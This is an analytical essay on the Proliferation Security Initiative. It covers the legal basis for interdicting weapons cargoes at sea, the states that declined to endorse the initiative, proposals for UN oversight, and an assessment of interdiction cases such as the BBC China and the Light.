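The Council went further with particular countries. Resolution 1718 banned trade in nuclear and missile goods with North Korea in 2006, and two months later Resolution 1737 banned trade with Iran in goods that could help its enrichment work or missiles. Under these bans, selling the rotors to either country is illegal even if both governments want the sale. The bans do more to justify seizing the cargo than boarding the ship.

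For North Korea, Resolution 1874 of 2009 called on states to inspect suspect ships on the high seas with the flag state's consent. If the flag state refuses, the foreign navy may not board, but the flag state must order the ship to a suitable port for inspection. Under a resolution of September 2017, if the flag state does neither, the Council's sanctions committee can consider blacklisting the ship. If the committee blacklists it, the flag state must strike it from its register. An American draft would have let navies use force to inspect blacklisted ships, but the United States dropped the idea after China and Russia objected.

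In December 2017 the Council required states to seize ships in their ports when they had reasonable grounds to believe the ships had carried banned goods. It also allowed states to seize ships under their jurisdiction in their territorial waters. In 2018 some endorsing states issued a joint statement supporting the 2017 inspection rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*.

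The Iran resolutions were weaker at sea. Resolution 1929 of 2010 notes that states can request inspections on the high seas with the flag state's consent. It only "calls upon" states to inspect suspect cargo in their territory, although Dunne describes the port inspections as compulsory. If inspectors find banned goods, states must seize and dispose of them.

The Council lifted these measures in January 2016 under the nuclear deal with Iran. Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring them in August 2025, and the measures returned on 28 September. China, Russia and Iran denied that the restoration was valid.

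The return of the UN resolutions on Iran changed little about who may board the freighter. The resolution that endorsed the nuclear deal had already called for inspections of suspect cargo in port, and for cooperation in high-seas inspections with the flag state's consent. The rules on the rotors changed more. Under the deal, a supplier could ask the Security Council to approve a nuclear sale to Iran. The restored resolutions ban sales that could help Iran enrich uranium and oblige states to seize such goods when inspectors find them. Dutch officials who accept the restoration now have firmer grounds to seize the rotors in Rotterdam, while officials in a Chinese port would follow their government's view that they have no duty to do so.

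### Self-defence and changing custom

Bolton at first defended interdictions without consent as collective self-defence, which would have removed the need to ask the Marshall Islands for it. The initiative's other founders did not endorse the argument, and he stopped making it. Shulman (2006), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative and the Evolution of the Law*, sympathised with the policy but called the argument "overreaching".

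The UN Charter recognises self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments extend the right to an attack that is about to happen. Rotors for a plant that may take years to produce bomb material do not meet that test. A ship carrying a finished weapon to a group that has announced an attack would be a much stronger case. Supporters of earlier interdiction reply that waiting until an attack is about to happen could be fatal. That is a serious argument for changing the law, but the change would let any government stop a rival's trade based on intelligence that nobody else could check.

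Shulman placed more hope in new customary law. He argued that the initiative was helping to create a rule permitting force against shipments of weapons of mass destruction, much as states had gradually outlawed piracy and the slave trade.

Governments' written commitments mostly suggest that boarding a ship requires the flag state's permission. The boarding agreements, the 2005 Protocol and the Council's resolutions all provide for obtaining it. A government might seek permission out of courtesy, but it is hard to explain why the United States negotiated eleven treaties if it believed it could already board without permission.

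Recent boardings are a better test because some took place without the flag state's evident consent. In September 2025 French forces boarded the tanker *Boracay* off France because they doubted its nationality. That December US forces seized the tanker *Skipper* near Venezuela. Guyana said the ship was falsely flying its flag, which gave the Americans a ground for boarding it as a ship without nationality. A warrant from a US court gave them a separate ground, under American law, for seizing it.

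The *Marinera*, formerly the *Bella 1*, was a harder case. The US Coast Guard chased it across the Atlantic after it had sailed under a false flag, and during the chase its crew painted a Russian flag on the hull. Russia said it had registered the ship, and it protested when US forces seized the vessel in January 2026. The White House replied that the ship was stateless and that a court had ordered its seizure. The dispute was over whether a ship could gain Russia's protection mid-voyage. Neither government argued that the cargo alone would justify boarding a properly registered ship. All three tankers were targets of oil sanctions or suspected of evading them, and none was accused of carrying nuclear goods.

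A boarding in the Indian Ocean in November 2025 resembles the freighter case more closely. American officials told reporters the following month that US forces had boarded a ship travelling from China to Iran, taken parts useful for conventional weapons and let the ship continue. They did not publicly say whether the flag state had consented or which law allowed the seizure. If the flag state had not consented, the operation could support Shulman's prediction about what states would do. It would provide much weaker support for his prediction about the law, because the United States had offered no public legal claim for other governments to accept or reject.

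## States that refused to endorse the Proliferation Security Initiative, since 2003

In November 2025, US forces in the Indian Ocean boarded a ship sailing from China to Iran, neither of which has endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative. A year earlier, 116 states (115 of the UN's 193 members and the Holy See) had endorsed it. Those that stayed out include several of the states best placed to send, receive or stop a weapons cargo.

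### Counting the endorsements

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the number of endorsing states grew from eleven founders in 2003 to 98 by May 2010, and Malaysia became the 103rd in April 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) lists 105 countries and the Holy See as of June 2018. Five years later, VOA Korea (2023) reported that the US State Department's total was still 106.

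Ten more states joined in 2024, most of them African. Five announced their decision around the time of a meeting that the United States and Morocco hosted in Marrakesh. The year before, an American official had called Africa "underrepresented" (Davenport 2023, *PSI Celebrates 20 Years*).

Published totals differ partly because some leave out the Holy See and others are out of date. The earliest totals are the least reliable because American officials then counted states that "supported" the initiative. Valencia complained in 2006 that it was almost impossible to get an official list, apparently because some supporters had never publicly endorsed the principles.

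Russia's exit hardly shows in the totals. The U.S. Department of State's *Tonga Endorses the Proliferation Security Initiative* (2024) describes Tonga as the 115th endorsing state and the ninth to join that year, so the total at the start of 2024 was 106. The Initiative's November 2024 list is consistent with this figure and omits Russia. Apparently, officials had stopped counting Russia by the end of 2023 and a new endorsement had offset its exit in the total.

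An endorsement is also weak evidence of what a government will do. Only about 70 states attended the twentieth-anniversary meeting in 2023. Afghanistan is still on the list of endorsers, although the Taliban overthrew the government that endorsed the principles. The list also includes Cambodia, which had registered the *So San*, and Yemen, which bought the missiles the ship was carrying.

### Where the gaps are

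| | Endorsing states | States outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Strait of Malacca and nearby straits** | Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Indonesia |
| **Strait of Hormuz** | Oman, United Arab Emirates | Iran |
| **Southern entrance to the Red Sea** | Djibouti, Yemen | Eritrea |
| **Suez Canal** | None | Egypt |
| **Panama Canal** | Panama | None |
| **Ship registries** | Panama, Liberia, Marshall Islands, Malta, Bahamas, Singapore, Greece | China (with Hong Kong), Russia, India, Indonesia, Iran |
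| **Nuclear-armed states** | United States, Britain, France, Israel | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea |
| **Other states that have built enrichment plants** | Argentina, Germany, Japan, Netherlands | Brazil, Iran, South Africa |

The initiative's coverage is best among the ship registries. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2012 SIPRI study which found that ships under flags of convenience (registries that accept foreign owners) accounted for over 70 per cent of reported sea transfers of destabilising arms, dual-use goods and narcotics. The five registries that appeared most often, those of Panama, Liberia, Belize, Malta and Honduras, all belong to states that have endorsed the initiative. But Cameroon, the Comoros and Tanzania, where a trafficker could register a ship instead, have not endorsed it.

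The gaps matter more on land and in the air. A cargo plane carrying centrifuge rotors from North Korea to Iran could cross China and Pakistan without entering an endorsing state's airspace. Russia and Iran can trade across the Caspian Sea without using an endorsing state's port. More endorsements from small maritime states would not close either route.

### China and the *Yinhe*

In the summer of 1993, American intelligence agencies believed that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying two ingredients of poison gas to Iran. ADST's *Spy vs Spy* (2018) gives the recollections of John Tkacik, then a China specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau. The intelligence report on the ship, supposedly "solid gold", went straight to President Clinton.

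US warships and aircraft followed the ship around the Persian Gulf for nearly a month while American diplomats looked for a port that would let it in for an inspection. Saudi officials then led a search of its 600 containers at Dammam, with Chinese officials present and American experts assisting. The suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens. The State Department admitted the search had found no trace of the chemicals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

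The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that China called the United States a "self-styled world cop" and demanded a public apology and compensation for the search of a ship. China received neither. The Statement of Interdiction Principles would have permitted much of what happened, because the Americans had not boarded the ship at sea and China had agreed to the search in port. The statement does not mention compensating the owner of a ship that officials delay by mistake.

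Chinese diplomats objected to the initiative on legal grounds. When it had only eleven members, the Foreign Ministry's arms control director, Liu Jieyi, expressed "serious reservations" to reporters about how the group would carry out interdictions, according to Dawn. In December 2003 a ministry spokesman said China understood the founders' concerns but that other countries had doubts about the legitimacy, effectiveness and impact of their methods (China Daily's *FM stresses nation's proliferation stance*, 2003).

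Liu's successor, Zhang Yan, gave the fullest explanation in 2005, at the launch of a government white paper described in TerraDaily's *China Wont Sign On To PSI*. He said China shared the initiative's aims, but that the initiative had "failed to completely exclude" interdictions outside existing international law, SpaceDaily reported. He was objecting to what the endorsing states might do later, since they had already endorsed a text that called for obeying the law. The worry was reasonable, because Bolton had argued for boardings without consent. The *Yinhe* incident probably added to the worry, though these statements do not mention the ship.

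China stayed out of the initiative but cooperated in practice. In 2003 it agreed to let officials screen US-bound containers in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Bolton spoke in 2004 of "some operational cooperation" with China on interdictions, according to Eben Kaplan's background paper for the Council on Foreign Relations. Chinese officials attended the initiative's fifth-anniversary meeting in 2008. Afterwards one of them told an American diplomat that China's position had not changed but that this had not prevented cooperation, according to a leaked cable that Scoop reprinted as *China's Reaction*.

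China's objection has since become broader. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025) calls for universal participation and democratic decision-making in any new non-proliferation mechanism, and for an end to "unilateralism and double standards". It does not name the initiative, but the initiative does not meet these demands, because eleven states wrote it for themselves. In April 2026 a US destroyer opened fire while intercepting the *Touska*, an Iranian-flagged cargo ship, in the north Arabian Sea. China expressed concern about the "forced interception" and urged further talks, according to Al-Monitor's *China voices concern over US seizure of Iranian cargo ship* (2026).

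### India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Iran

India sent observers to the initiative's exercises in 2007 and 2009 but never endorsed its principles. Indian officials disliked joining at a lower rank than the core group of states that had written the rules. The core group later disbanded amid complaints about its secrecy, which removed the formal difference in rank.

India's other objection was to the 2005 Protocol, whose exception for nuclear trade lets a shipping company carry unsafeguarded uranium to China but not to India. States can endorse the initiative without accepting the protocol, but Indian officials saw the two as parts of one American project. One of the initiative's principles is also that endorsing states should help strengthen international law.

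India did not endorse the initiative despite American pressure. In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which opened the way to civil nuclear trade with India and made India's full participation in the initiative a goal of US policy. The Indian government depended at the time on left-wing parties that opposed closer military ties with the United States. India obtained the nuclear trade in 2008 without endorsing the initiative. Endorsement also would not have given India anything like the veto it later gained in three of the export control regimes.

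Indonesia refused to join when the US Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, asked it to in March 2006, saying that the initiative contravened the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Indonesia had claimed sovereignty over the waters between its islands since 1957, and the convention grants it that sovereignty on condition that it lets foreign ships pass through. Indonesian officials feared that foreign navies would start policing those waters.

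The Initiative's principles ask each coastal state to search suspect ships in its own waters, but do not give foreign navies the right to do so. The request creates a problem for Indonesia, which has promised not to hamper ships using the sea lanes through its islands. In June 2006 its defence minister said the government was considering partial participation, case by case, but nothing public came of this.

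Pakistan, too, observed the 2009 exercise in Singapore. It addressed the underlying question most clearly in April 2004, when its ambassador asked during the Security Council's debate on Resolution 1540 whether a body in which five nuclear-armed states held vetoes was the right one to oversee non-proliferation. Endorsing the initiative would also have required Pakistan to give up more than most states. According to a New York Times report cited by the Congressional Research Service, a Pakistani military aircraft collected missile parts in North Korea in 2002. No other state could lawfully have stopped a government plane, but an endorsing state promises not to carry such cargo itself.

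Iran had the simplest reason to refuse, since the founders had named it as a target. It remains a target. At the initiative's exercise in Tokyo in December 2025, participants pledged to carry out the restored UN resolutions on Iran, according to the statement published by AIDN. None of these four governments is known to have moved towards endorsement in 2025 or 2026.

### How Russia lost its place

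Russia had raised the same legal doubts as China. It had held back because it thought that intercepting cargo in transit did not fit accepted law, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Joins Proliferation Security Initiative*. It endorsed the principles in May 2004 after the United States had long urged it to join, although the founders had not changed the text. A government that wanted good relations with Washington could evidently set aside a legal objection of this kind.

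In October 2022 Italy withdrew Russia's invitation to an experts' meeting in Rome. The Italian Foreign Ministry's *Rome hosts Operational Experts Group session (Proliferation Security Initiative)* (2022) cites Russia's attack on Ukraine and its "non-cooperative attitude" in disarmament bodies, and says the main participating countries agreed. TASS's *Moscow protests Italy's move to block Russian delegates from PSI meeting* reported that Russia's foreign ministry protested that Russia was as full a member as Italy and rejected in advance any decisions the meeting might make.

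The initiative had no consensus rule, so a host could leave Russia out of a meeting, which the host of a Wassenaar meeting could not do. This made the initiative easier to protect from a hostile member. But Russia had no procedure for appealing, which confirmed India's suspicions about the standing of states outside the inner circle.

### The objections and the replies

The endorsing states reply that the initiative's text limits every action to what national and international law permit. This is a good answer to Indonesia's claim that the initiative itself breaks the law of the sea, but only a partial answer to China, which doubted that the United States would respect those limits.

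Endorsing states respond to the criticism of selective targeting by saying that the principles name no country and apply to anyone who trades in the banned weapons. Bolton's answer about Israel, India and Pakistan weakens that response. But selective targeting does not explain why India and Pakistan stayed out, since both benefited from it.

The Arms Control Association notes that any state can join by endorsing the principles, and that none has to take part in a particular operation. However, twenty states do most of the planning. The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Operational Experts Group* describes them as playing "a leading role". None of the twenty is African or Arab, and only Singapore is from Southeast Asia. A new endorsing state gets access to training and contacts but no say over who joins that group.

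**Lack of accountability.** Officials defend secrecy as necessary to protect their sources and future operations. Each government also answers to its own courts and parliament, and a 2007 law requires the US administration to report its plans for the initiative to Congress. None of this would help a foreign shipowner in the position of the *Yinhe*'s owner. This would have been the easiest of the four objections to meet. The American boarding agreements and the 2005 Protocol deal with compensation, so the endorsing states could also have promised to pay for mistakes without creating an organisation or revealing any intelligence.

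### Why South Korea and Malaysia changed course

South Korea was a close American ally but feared provoking North Korea. It had sent observers to some exercises, which may be why Valencia listed it as a nominal member in 2006 and as an absentee two years later. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, American officials pressed Seoul to do more, but President Roh Moo-hyun's government, which favoured engagement with the North, declined to endorse the initiative.

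Lee Myung-bak, who took a harder line on North Korea, became South Korea's president in February 2008. In May of that year, his defence minister said the country was considering joining the initiative. North Korea warned that it would treat South Korea's joining as an act of war. North Korea tested a second nuclear device on 25 May 2009, and South Korea endorsed the initiative's principles the next day.

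South Korea endorsed the initiative right after North Korea's 2009 nuclear test, but it had not done so after the 2006 test, despite American pressure. South Korea's change of government between the two tests therefore seems to have mattered most. The country has since hosted several of the initiative's exercises and now belongs to its experts' group.

Malaysia told President Obama during his visit in April 2014 that it would join the initiative, as Garamone (2014) reported. No comparable shock preceded its decision. Like Indonesia, Malaysia was wary of foreign navies in the Strait of Malacca. It had been embarrassed in 2004, when investigators traced centrifuge parts bound for Libya to a Malaysian factory. It attended the 2009 exercise in Singapore as an observer and passed its first comprehensive export control law in 2010.

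That sequence suggests that Malaysia was persuaded gradually and that the visit gave it an occasion to endorse. Thailand had also endorsed around an Obama visit, in November 2012. Malaysia's private reasons are harder to establish, and it may have valued better relations with Washington more than the initiative itself. By 2014, endorsing would also have required little new legislation. India also received presidential visits but did not endorse, so such visits seem to work on governments whose objections have already weakened.

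### Proposals to bring the initiative under the United Nations

In December 2004, a High-level Panel on threats to international security, appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, recommended encouraging all states to join the initiative. Its members included Qian Qichen, who had been China's foreign minister during the *Yinhe* affair. He served in a personal capacity, however, and the recommendation did not change Chinese policy.

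In 2005, Annan also praised the initiative for filling "a gap in our defenses". American officials cited this as support for the initiative, but Valencia called that claim a half-truth. Annan preferred collective action through the UN and held that only the Security Council could make the use of force legitimate.

Even some sympathetic Americans wanted the UN to have a role. Barry Coceano, a US Navy commander, argued in a 2004 paper for the Atlantic Council that the initiative needed a resolution from the Security Council or the General Assembly and would fail if other countries saw it as a tool of American policy. He also wanted a partnership with NATO, which would have strengthened that impression in Moscow and Beijing.

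Valencia set out the most detailed plan in his 2008 essay for the Nautilus Institute. Under it, the Security Council would authorise force to intercept weapons cargoes on the high seas and in territorial waters, either generally or in particular cases. A neutral committee, perhaps modelled on the one that monitors Resolution 1540, would assess intelligence, define "good cause", coordinate and fund operations, and recommend or decide on interdictions.

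A UN Security Council mandate could have let navies board a suspect ship without the flag state's consent, which endorsements of the initiative cannot do. It would also have bound the states that refused to endorse. A committee could have reviewed mistakes and published reasons for its decisions.

The Resolution 1540 committee, however, would have had trouble being neutral, because all fifteen Security Council members sit on it and it works by consensus. In 2026 China, Russia and Pakistan could each have seen the evidence against a ship and blocked its interception. A ship could also have reached port while the members argued.

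The plan would not have satisfied most of the refusing states either. China would have gained a veto, which would have answered its main complaint. India has no permanent seat and had objected in the 2004 debate to the Security Council making law for all states, so it would have had less say than it had with an initiative it could ignore. Indonesia would have faced a mandate for foreign states to use force in territorial waters, a greater threat to its sovereignty than anything in the principles.

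The Council later adopted a much narrower version of Valencia's idea in its resolutions on North Korea. China and Russia voted for them after rejecting a general power. The endorsing states could use such mandates when available and otherwise rely on national law, without giving the Council control over every operation.

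## What the Proliferation Security Initiative has stopped, since 2003

American officials who defended the initiative against proposals for UN control pointed to its results, above all the interception of a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Four of the eleven founders stopped the shipment in October 2003, a month after the group published its principles. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme that December.

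### The *BBC China*

The parts came from a Malaysian factory that worked for the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. This was the factory's fourth shipment, according to *AQ Khan Redux?*, an analysis from RUSI, a London defence institute. The CIA had penetrated the factory, and spy satellites followed the crates to Dubai, according to a press account reposted by OODA Loop. There the smugglers relabelled them "used machinery" and loaded them onto the *BBC China*, a German-owned freighter.

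American and British intelligence agencies alerted the Germans, who contacted the ship's owner, BBC Chartering and Logistic. The company ordered the ship to an Italian port, CBS News reported. It was then less than two days from Libya, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand*. A US Navy ship escorted it to Taranto, where investigators found several thousand centrifuge components, as described in DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*.

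The owner's cooperation mattered more than some accounts suggest, because the ship flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, which did not sign a boarding agreement with the United States until 2010. The owner told the captain to change course, so nobody had to ask the flag state for permission to board by force, and the search could take place in port. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2009), a study by former officials who had helped create the initiative, mistakenly describes the ship as German-flagged, which would have let Germany authorise a boarding at sea.

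The search missed another container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. By then Libya had renounced the programme, and it reported the delivery.

### Whose operation was it?

The Bush administration credited the initiative with the seizure. In February 2004 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said the initiative had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. Bolton and other officials repeated the claim for more than a year.

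John Wolf, who had been assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time, contradicted them in May 2005. He told Arms Control Today that the operation was "separate" from the initiative and grew out of earlier efforts to track the Khan network. A foreign official who knew the case agreed, calling it "in the spirit of PSI" but not part of it. In *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, Boese compared their accounts with the administration's statements, which were already changing. On 27 May Rice, by then secretary of state, called the seizure a very important success of the initiative and wrongly said that the cargo came from North Korea. Four days later she said only that the initiative had provided the "framework for action". Her spokesman said that other efforts had contributed and that the initiative had been at an early stage.

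The best evidence for the administration comes from a German official interviewed for the National Institute study. He said his government went through no particular decision process when the Americans and British asked for help, because it had just promised to do this kind of thing. The study concludes that it is hard to say whether the seizure would have happened without the initiative, but that the initiative helped it happen quickly and smoothly.

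An earlier case suggests that Germany would have helped without the initiative. In April 2003, about seven weeks before the Krakow speech, German and French officials tracked a French freighter, the *Ville de Virgo*, and had it unload aluminium tubes in Egypt. The tubes had left Hamburg for North Korea, apparently for use in centrifuges. As with the *BBC China*, the officials relied on intelligence, a commercial ship and a Mediterranean port, but they had no Statement of Interdiction Principles to cite. The initiative may have saved hours or days of argument over the *BBC China*, which mattered because the ship was so close to Libya. It did not supply the intelligence, the legal authority or the owner's consent.

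### Did the seizure make Libya disarm?

Bolton said in September 2004 that the seizure had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision. The seizure cannot have prompted Libya to start negotiating, because Libya had opened secret talks on its weapons programmes with Britain and the United States in March 2003, more than six months before the ship reached Taranto and more than two months before Bush announced the initiative.

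The seizure may still have changed the course of the talks. Before it, Libya had not given a date for American and British experts to visit its weapons sites. US officials told reporters that inspectors were in the country within two weeks of the seizure. The Libyans also now knew that the United States and Britain could prove they were buying centrifuges, which would have made it much harder to offer up their chemical weapons and missiles while hiding the enrichment work.

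That sequence supports the claim that the seizure sped up access, but it does not show that Libya would otherwise have kept the programme. Muammar Gaddafi had been trying for years to end his country's isolation. In September 2003 the Security Council had lifted its sanctions over the Lockerbie bombing, but the American sanctions remained, and the invasion of Iraq had given him another reason to settle. The Mail & Guardian reported that some people thought at the time that the seizure might make Libya harder to win over. According to Dawn, the State Department's spokesman claimed the operation as a success for the initiative but would not say that it had been Gaddafi's main reason for giving up the programme.

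### Eleven, two dozen or fifty

On 31 May 2005, Rice announced that the United States and ten partners had cooperated on 11 "successful efforts" in the previous nine months. According to the Arms Control Association, Bolton's successor, Robert Joseph, claimed a year later that there had been roughly two dozen in the twelve months to April 2006. Joseph's successor, John Rood, spoke of "dozens" in 2008. In April 2009 a former senior official told the National Institute that the total was about 50.

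These figures cannot be compared over time because the officials counted different things. Rice included efforts by the United States and a single partner. Joseph counted the times participants had cooperated to prevent "transfers of concern". The former official counted only operations that the governments consciously connected with the initiative, so his total depended on what officials had in mind at the time. Two years later, Belcher credited the initiative with more than two dozen interdictions, which might be consistent with 50 but does little to confirm it.

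Rice described some of her eleven cases in general terms. She said partners had stopped goods for missile programmes in Iran and elsewhere, including equipment for making propellant, and had kept Iran from buying items for its nuclear programme. She did not name a ship, a supplier or a partner, so outsiders cannot check any of these cases.

The United States disclosed more in 2008, when it described five cases at the initiative's fifth-anniversary meeting and later to non-governmental organisations. It still withheld the names of the governments that had acted.

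| Date | Cargo and destination | What happened | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February 2005** | Coolers for Iran's heavy-water reactor programme | A European government refused an export licence after an American tip | National export law |
| **November 2006** | Chromium-nickel steel plates for Iran, usable in missiles | A third country stopped the plates and returned them to the supplier's country | Resolution 1696 |
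| **February 2007** | American equipment for testing missile components, bound for Syria | Port authorities seized it and sent it back | Not disclosed, but the authorities acted in their own port |
| **April 2007** | Sodium perchlorate for Iran, usable in rocket fuel | An Asian government returned it after its diversion to a port there | Resolution 1737 barred the buyer from receiving certain missile technology |
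| **June 2007** | Suspected missile cargo on a Syrian aircraft's planned flight to North Korea and back | A country refused overflight, and the flight did not take place | Resolution 1718 |

None of the five governments had to board a ship on the high seas. The first case was a licensing decision, which is what the export control regimes ordinarily deal with. It also falls within the nine months Rice described. If it was one of the eleven cases she counted, her total included a sale that a government had refused to license as well as cargoes stopped in transit.

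The initiative's contribution is difficult to see in most of these cases. American officials can warn a friendly customs service about a shipment without it, and did so before 2003. Officials who had trained together may have responded faster or known better what evidence to request, but the briefing did not show this. The initiative most plausibly made a difference in the refusal of overflight. Under its principles, states should deny passage to suspect aircraft in advance, a step many aviation authorities had probably never planned for. But a Security Council resolution also gave the government a separate reason to refuse. Three of the five cases involved such resolutions, so the founders of a group outside the UN relied on UN law for much of what they could show in public.

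### The *Kang Nam 1* and the *Light*

Two North Korean shipments to Myanmar show how much less the initiative could do when the people running the ship refused to help.

The *Kang Nam 1*, a North Korean freighter, left Nampo on 17 June 2009, five days after the Security Council adopted Resolution 1874. American officials suspected that it was carrying weapons, and the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* followed it south. The resolution allowed a boarding on the high seas only with North Korea's consent, and North Korea had said it would treat an interception as an act of war. But the resolution also forbade states to refuel North Korean ships that they reasonably believed were carrying banned goods. Singapore, a likely refuelling stop, said it would act appropriately if the ship arrived with such a cargo. The freighter turned back at the end of June. The United States never established publicly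 what was on board.

Singapore had worked with the Americans in the initiative's experts' group for five years, which probably made their conversation easier. But Singapore's duty to refuse fuel came from the UN Security Council and would have applied even if it had never endorsed the initiative's principles.

American officials had a better legal position in May 2011. They believed that the *Light*, a ship with a North Korean crew, was taking missile parts to Myanmar. It flew the flag of Belize, which had endorsed the principles and signed a boarding agreement with the United States in 2005. Belize gave permission, and the destroyer USS *McCampbell* caught up with the ship south of Shanghai on 26 May. The destroyer's crew asked four times to board, but the North Korean crew refused each time.

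The Americans could legally have boarded the ship anyway, but they feared a gunfight with North Koreans and were not certain what was in the containers. Belcher reports that they held back for political reasons. The United States instead asked governments in Southeast Asia to inspect the ship if it called at their ports. The *Light* turned back within days.

The initiative contributed more to this case than to any other on the public record. The agreement with Belize, which the United States had negotiated as part of the initiative, gave American officials someone to call and a procedure to follow. They might have obtained consent without it, as they had obtained Germany's help before 2003, but Belize was not a close ally with a long habit of sharing intelligence. Even with Belize's consent, no one boarded the *Light*, whose crew answered to the government suspected of selling the cargo rather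 than to a commercial owner with a reputation to protect, as the *BBC China* had.

In May 2012, South Korea seized 445 graphite cylinders, usable in missiles, from a Chinese ship at Busan. The cylinders were on their way from North Korea to Syria. South Korea had endorsed the initiative's principles three years earlier and belonged to its experts' group, but UN sanctions also required it to seize such goods. Outsiders know the details largely because the Security Council had a panel of experts to investigate the case, while the initiative has no equivalent panel.

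### What the auditors found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the initiative several times. In a classified 2006 report, it recommended that the State and Defense Departments set indicators to measure the initiative's results. The departments did not agree, but Congress took up the recommendation in a 2007 law. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2008) found that no agency had yet adopted any indicators, that the customs service was the only law enforcement agency with written guidance on the initiative, and that the administration had not submitted a budget report the law required.

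GAO found that American officials had worked mainly with the 19 other governments in the experts' group and had not built similar relationships with the more than 70 endorsing states outside it. States outside the group had hosted or co-hosted only six of the initiative's 36 exercises by September 2008. When the FBI ran a workshop in 2006 on recognising weapons-related goods, it invited only those 19 governments, which left out many of the customs services with the most to learn.

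A second audit, GAO's *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2012), found better planning but still no measures of results. The State Department had set a target of 100 endorsing states for 2009, missed it, and then set no targets for the next two years. GAO proposed that agencies trace effects step by step, for example from spending on legal training, to what officials learned, to new laws that let them seize cargo. The Defense Department partly agreed, while the State Department rejected the recommendation but said it supported such analysis.

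State and Defense officials also told the auditors that the initiative built countries' capacity to interdict, but that governments did not carry out interdictions as part of it. The officials said they could not credit successful interdictions to its activities. If that is right, Rice's eleven successes should not have been credited to the initiative. The officials may have been trying to avoid being judged by a measure they could not control, but their description fits the *BBC China* case better than Rice's does.

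The U.S. government spent little directly on the initiative. The Defense Department reported spending about $519,000 in its 2011 report, and the FBI spent about $750,000 on events in Hungary and Australia in 2009. These figures exclude ships and intelligence work that the government would have paid for anyway. Because the spending was so low, the initiative would not need to stop many shipments to be worthwhile. That may be why Congress kept asking for evidence but never treated the lack of it as a reason to withdraw.

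### Why the record is so hard to read

Rood said secrecy helps because some governments act more readily if nobody will publicise the result. It also lets officials choose which cases to release, and the five cases of 2008 were all successes. A fair test of the initiative would also include searches that found nothing, requests that partners refused and shipments that intelligence agencies discovered too late.

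Even a complete list of interdictions would not show clearly whether the initiative was working. American officials told GAO that a rise in interdictions could mean that customs services had improved, traffickers were sending more goods or deterrence had failed, while a fall could mean that traffickers had given up or had learned to hide their shipments.

Deterrence leaves the least evidence. Denmark's ambassador in Washington said in 2005 that missile shipments had "fallen significantly" since the initiative began. If so, the initiative may have been the cause, but buyers could also have run short of money, built their own missiles or switched to shipping parts. The cancelled Syrian flight is a better example because it was planned before the refusal and did not take place, though the cargo may later have travelled by another route.

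The National Institute found that traffickers were giving up stateless ships and avoiding the ports and territorial waters of endorsing states. This change is some evidence that the initiative, or the attention that came with it, made trafficking slower and more expensive. It also means that interdictions could fall while just as many goods arrived.

Aircraft offered another way to avoid interdiction. In December 2009 Thai officials searched a cargo plane that had stopped in Bangkok to refuel and found about 35 tonnes of North Korean weapons. The flight plan gave Iran as the destination. Thailand did not endorse the initiative's principles for another three years, but it could act under its own law and Resolution 1874. Taiwan, which has never been an endorsing state, seized chemicals from a North Korean freighter in August 2003. Because states that had not endorsed the initiative also made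 seizures, a seizure by an endorsing state may not have resulted from the initiative.

In 2006, Valencia compared the 12 interdictions then attributed to the initiative over three years with an average of 65.5 nuclear trafficking incidents a year in a Stanford University database, and called the result "rather poor". The two numbers measure different things. The Stanford researchers collected cases of stolen and lost radioactive material, many of which never involved an international shipment, while the initiative also covers missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Valencia asked a better question when he asked how the 12 compared with the number of interdictions in the years before 2003, since no official has published that figure.

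Comparing endorsing and non-endorsing states would also make it hard to measure the initiative's effect. The first governments to endorse had capable customs services and close ties to American intelligence, so they would probably have stopped more cargoes anyway. From 2006, UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran also gave both groups new duties, at about the time many smaller states were joining. Researchers would need to know what tips each government received and what it did with them, but those records are secret.

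### Exercises, laws and activity to 2026

Exercises are easier to count than interdictions. Their number fell from nine in 2004 to five in 2008. The National Institute attributed the drop to lost momentum, tighter budgets and the growing influence of foreign ministries over the experts' group. Australia, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States later agreed to take turns hosting a yearly exercise in the Asia-Pacific. By 2018 participants had held more than 85 exercises and workshops.

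An exercise can expose a practical problem before it ruins a real operation. It might show, for example, that a navy is allowed to board a ship but has nowhere to store a dangerous cargo. Officials may not fix the problem afterward. When Colombia's police asked the FBI for training in 2011, the bureau said it did not have the money.

New laws provide firmer evidence because anyone can read them. Singapore's main export control act took effect in January 2003, before the initiative existed, though the National Institute cites Singapore as a prime example of a participant that tightened its rules. Resolution 1540 has also required every state to have such controls since 2004. The initiative more plausibly had some influence on air transport law. Australia, one of its founders, proposed making it a crime to carry weapons of mass destruction on civil aircraft, and governments adopted a treaty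 doing so in Beijing in 2010. Belcher credits the initiative with influencing this treaty.

The initiative remained active in 2025 and 2026. Its *PSI Statements and Press Releases* lists an exercise in France in 2025 and regional meetings for the Balkans and for the Nordic and Baltic states. During a Tokyo exercise in December 2025, ships from Japan, Australia, South Korea and the United States practised off the Boso Peninsula while Japanese police and customs officers rehearsed in port. The participants' joint statement, which Japan's foreign ministry published, shows that the agenda had widened to include cryptocurrency payments and technology transfers that involve no physical shipment, neither of which a navy can stop.

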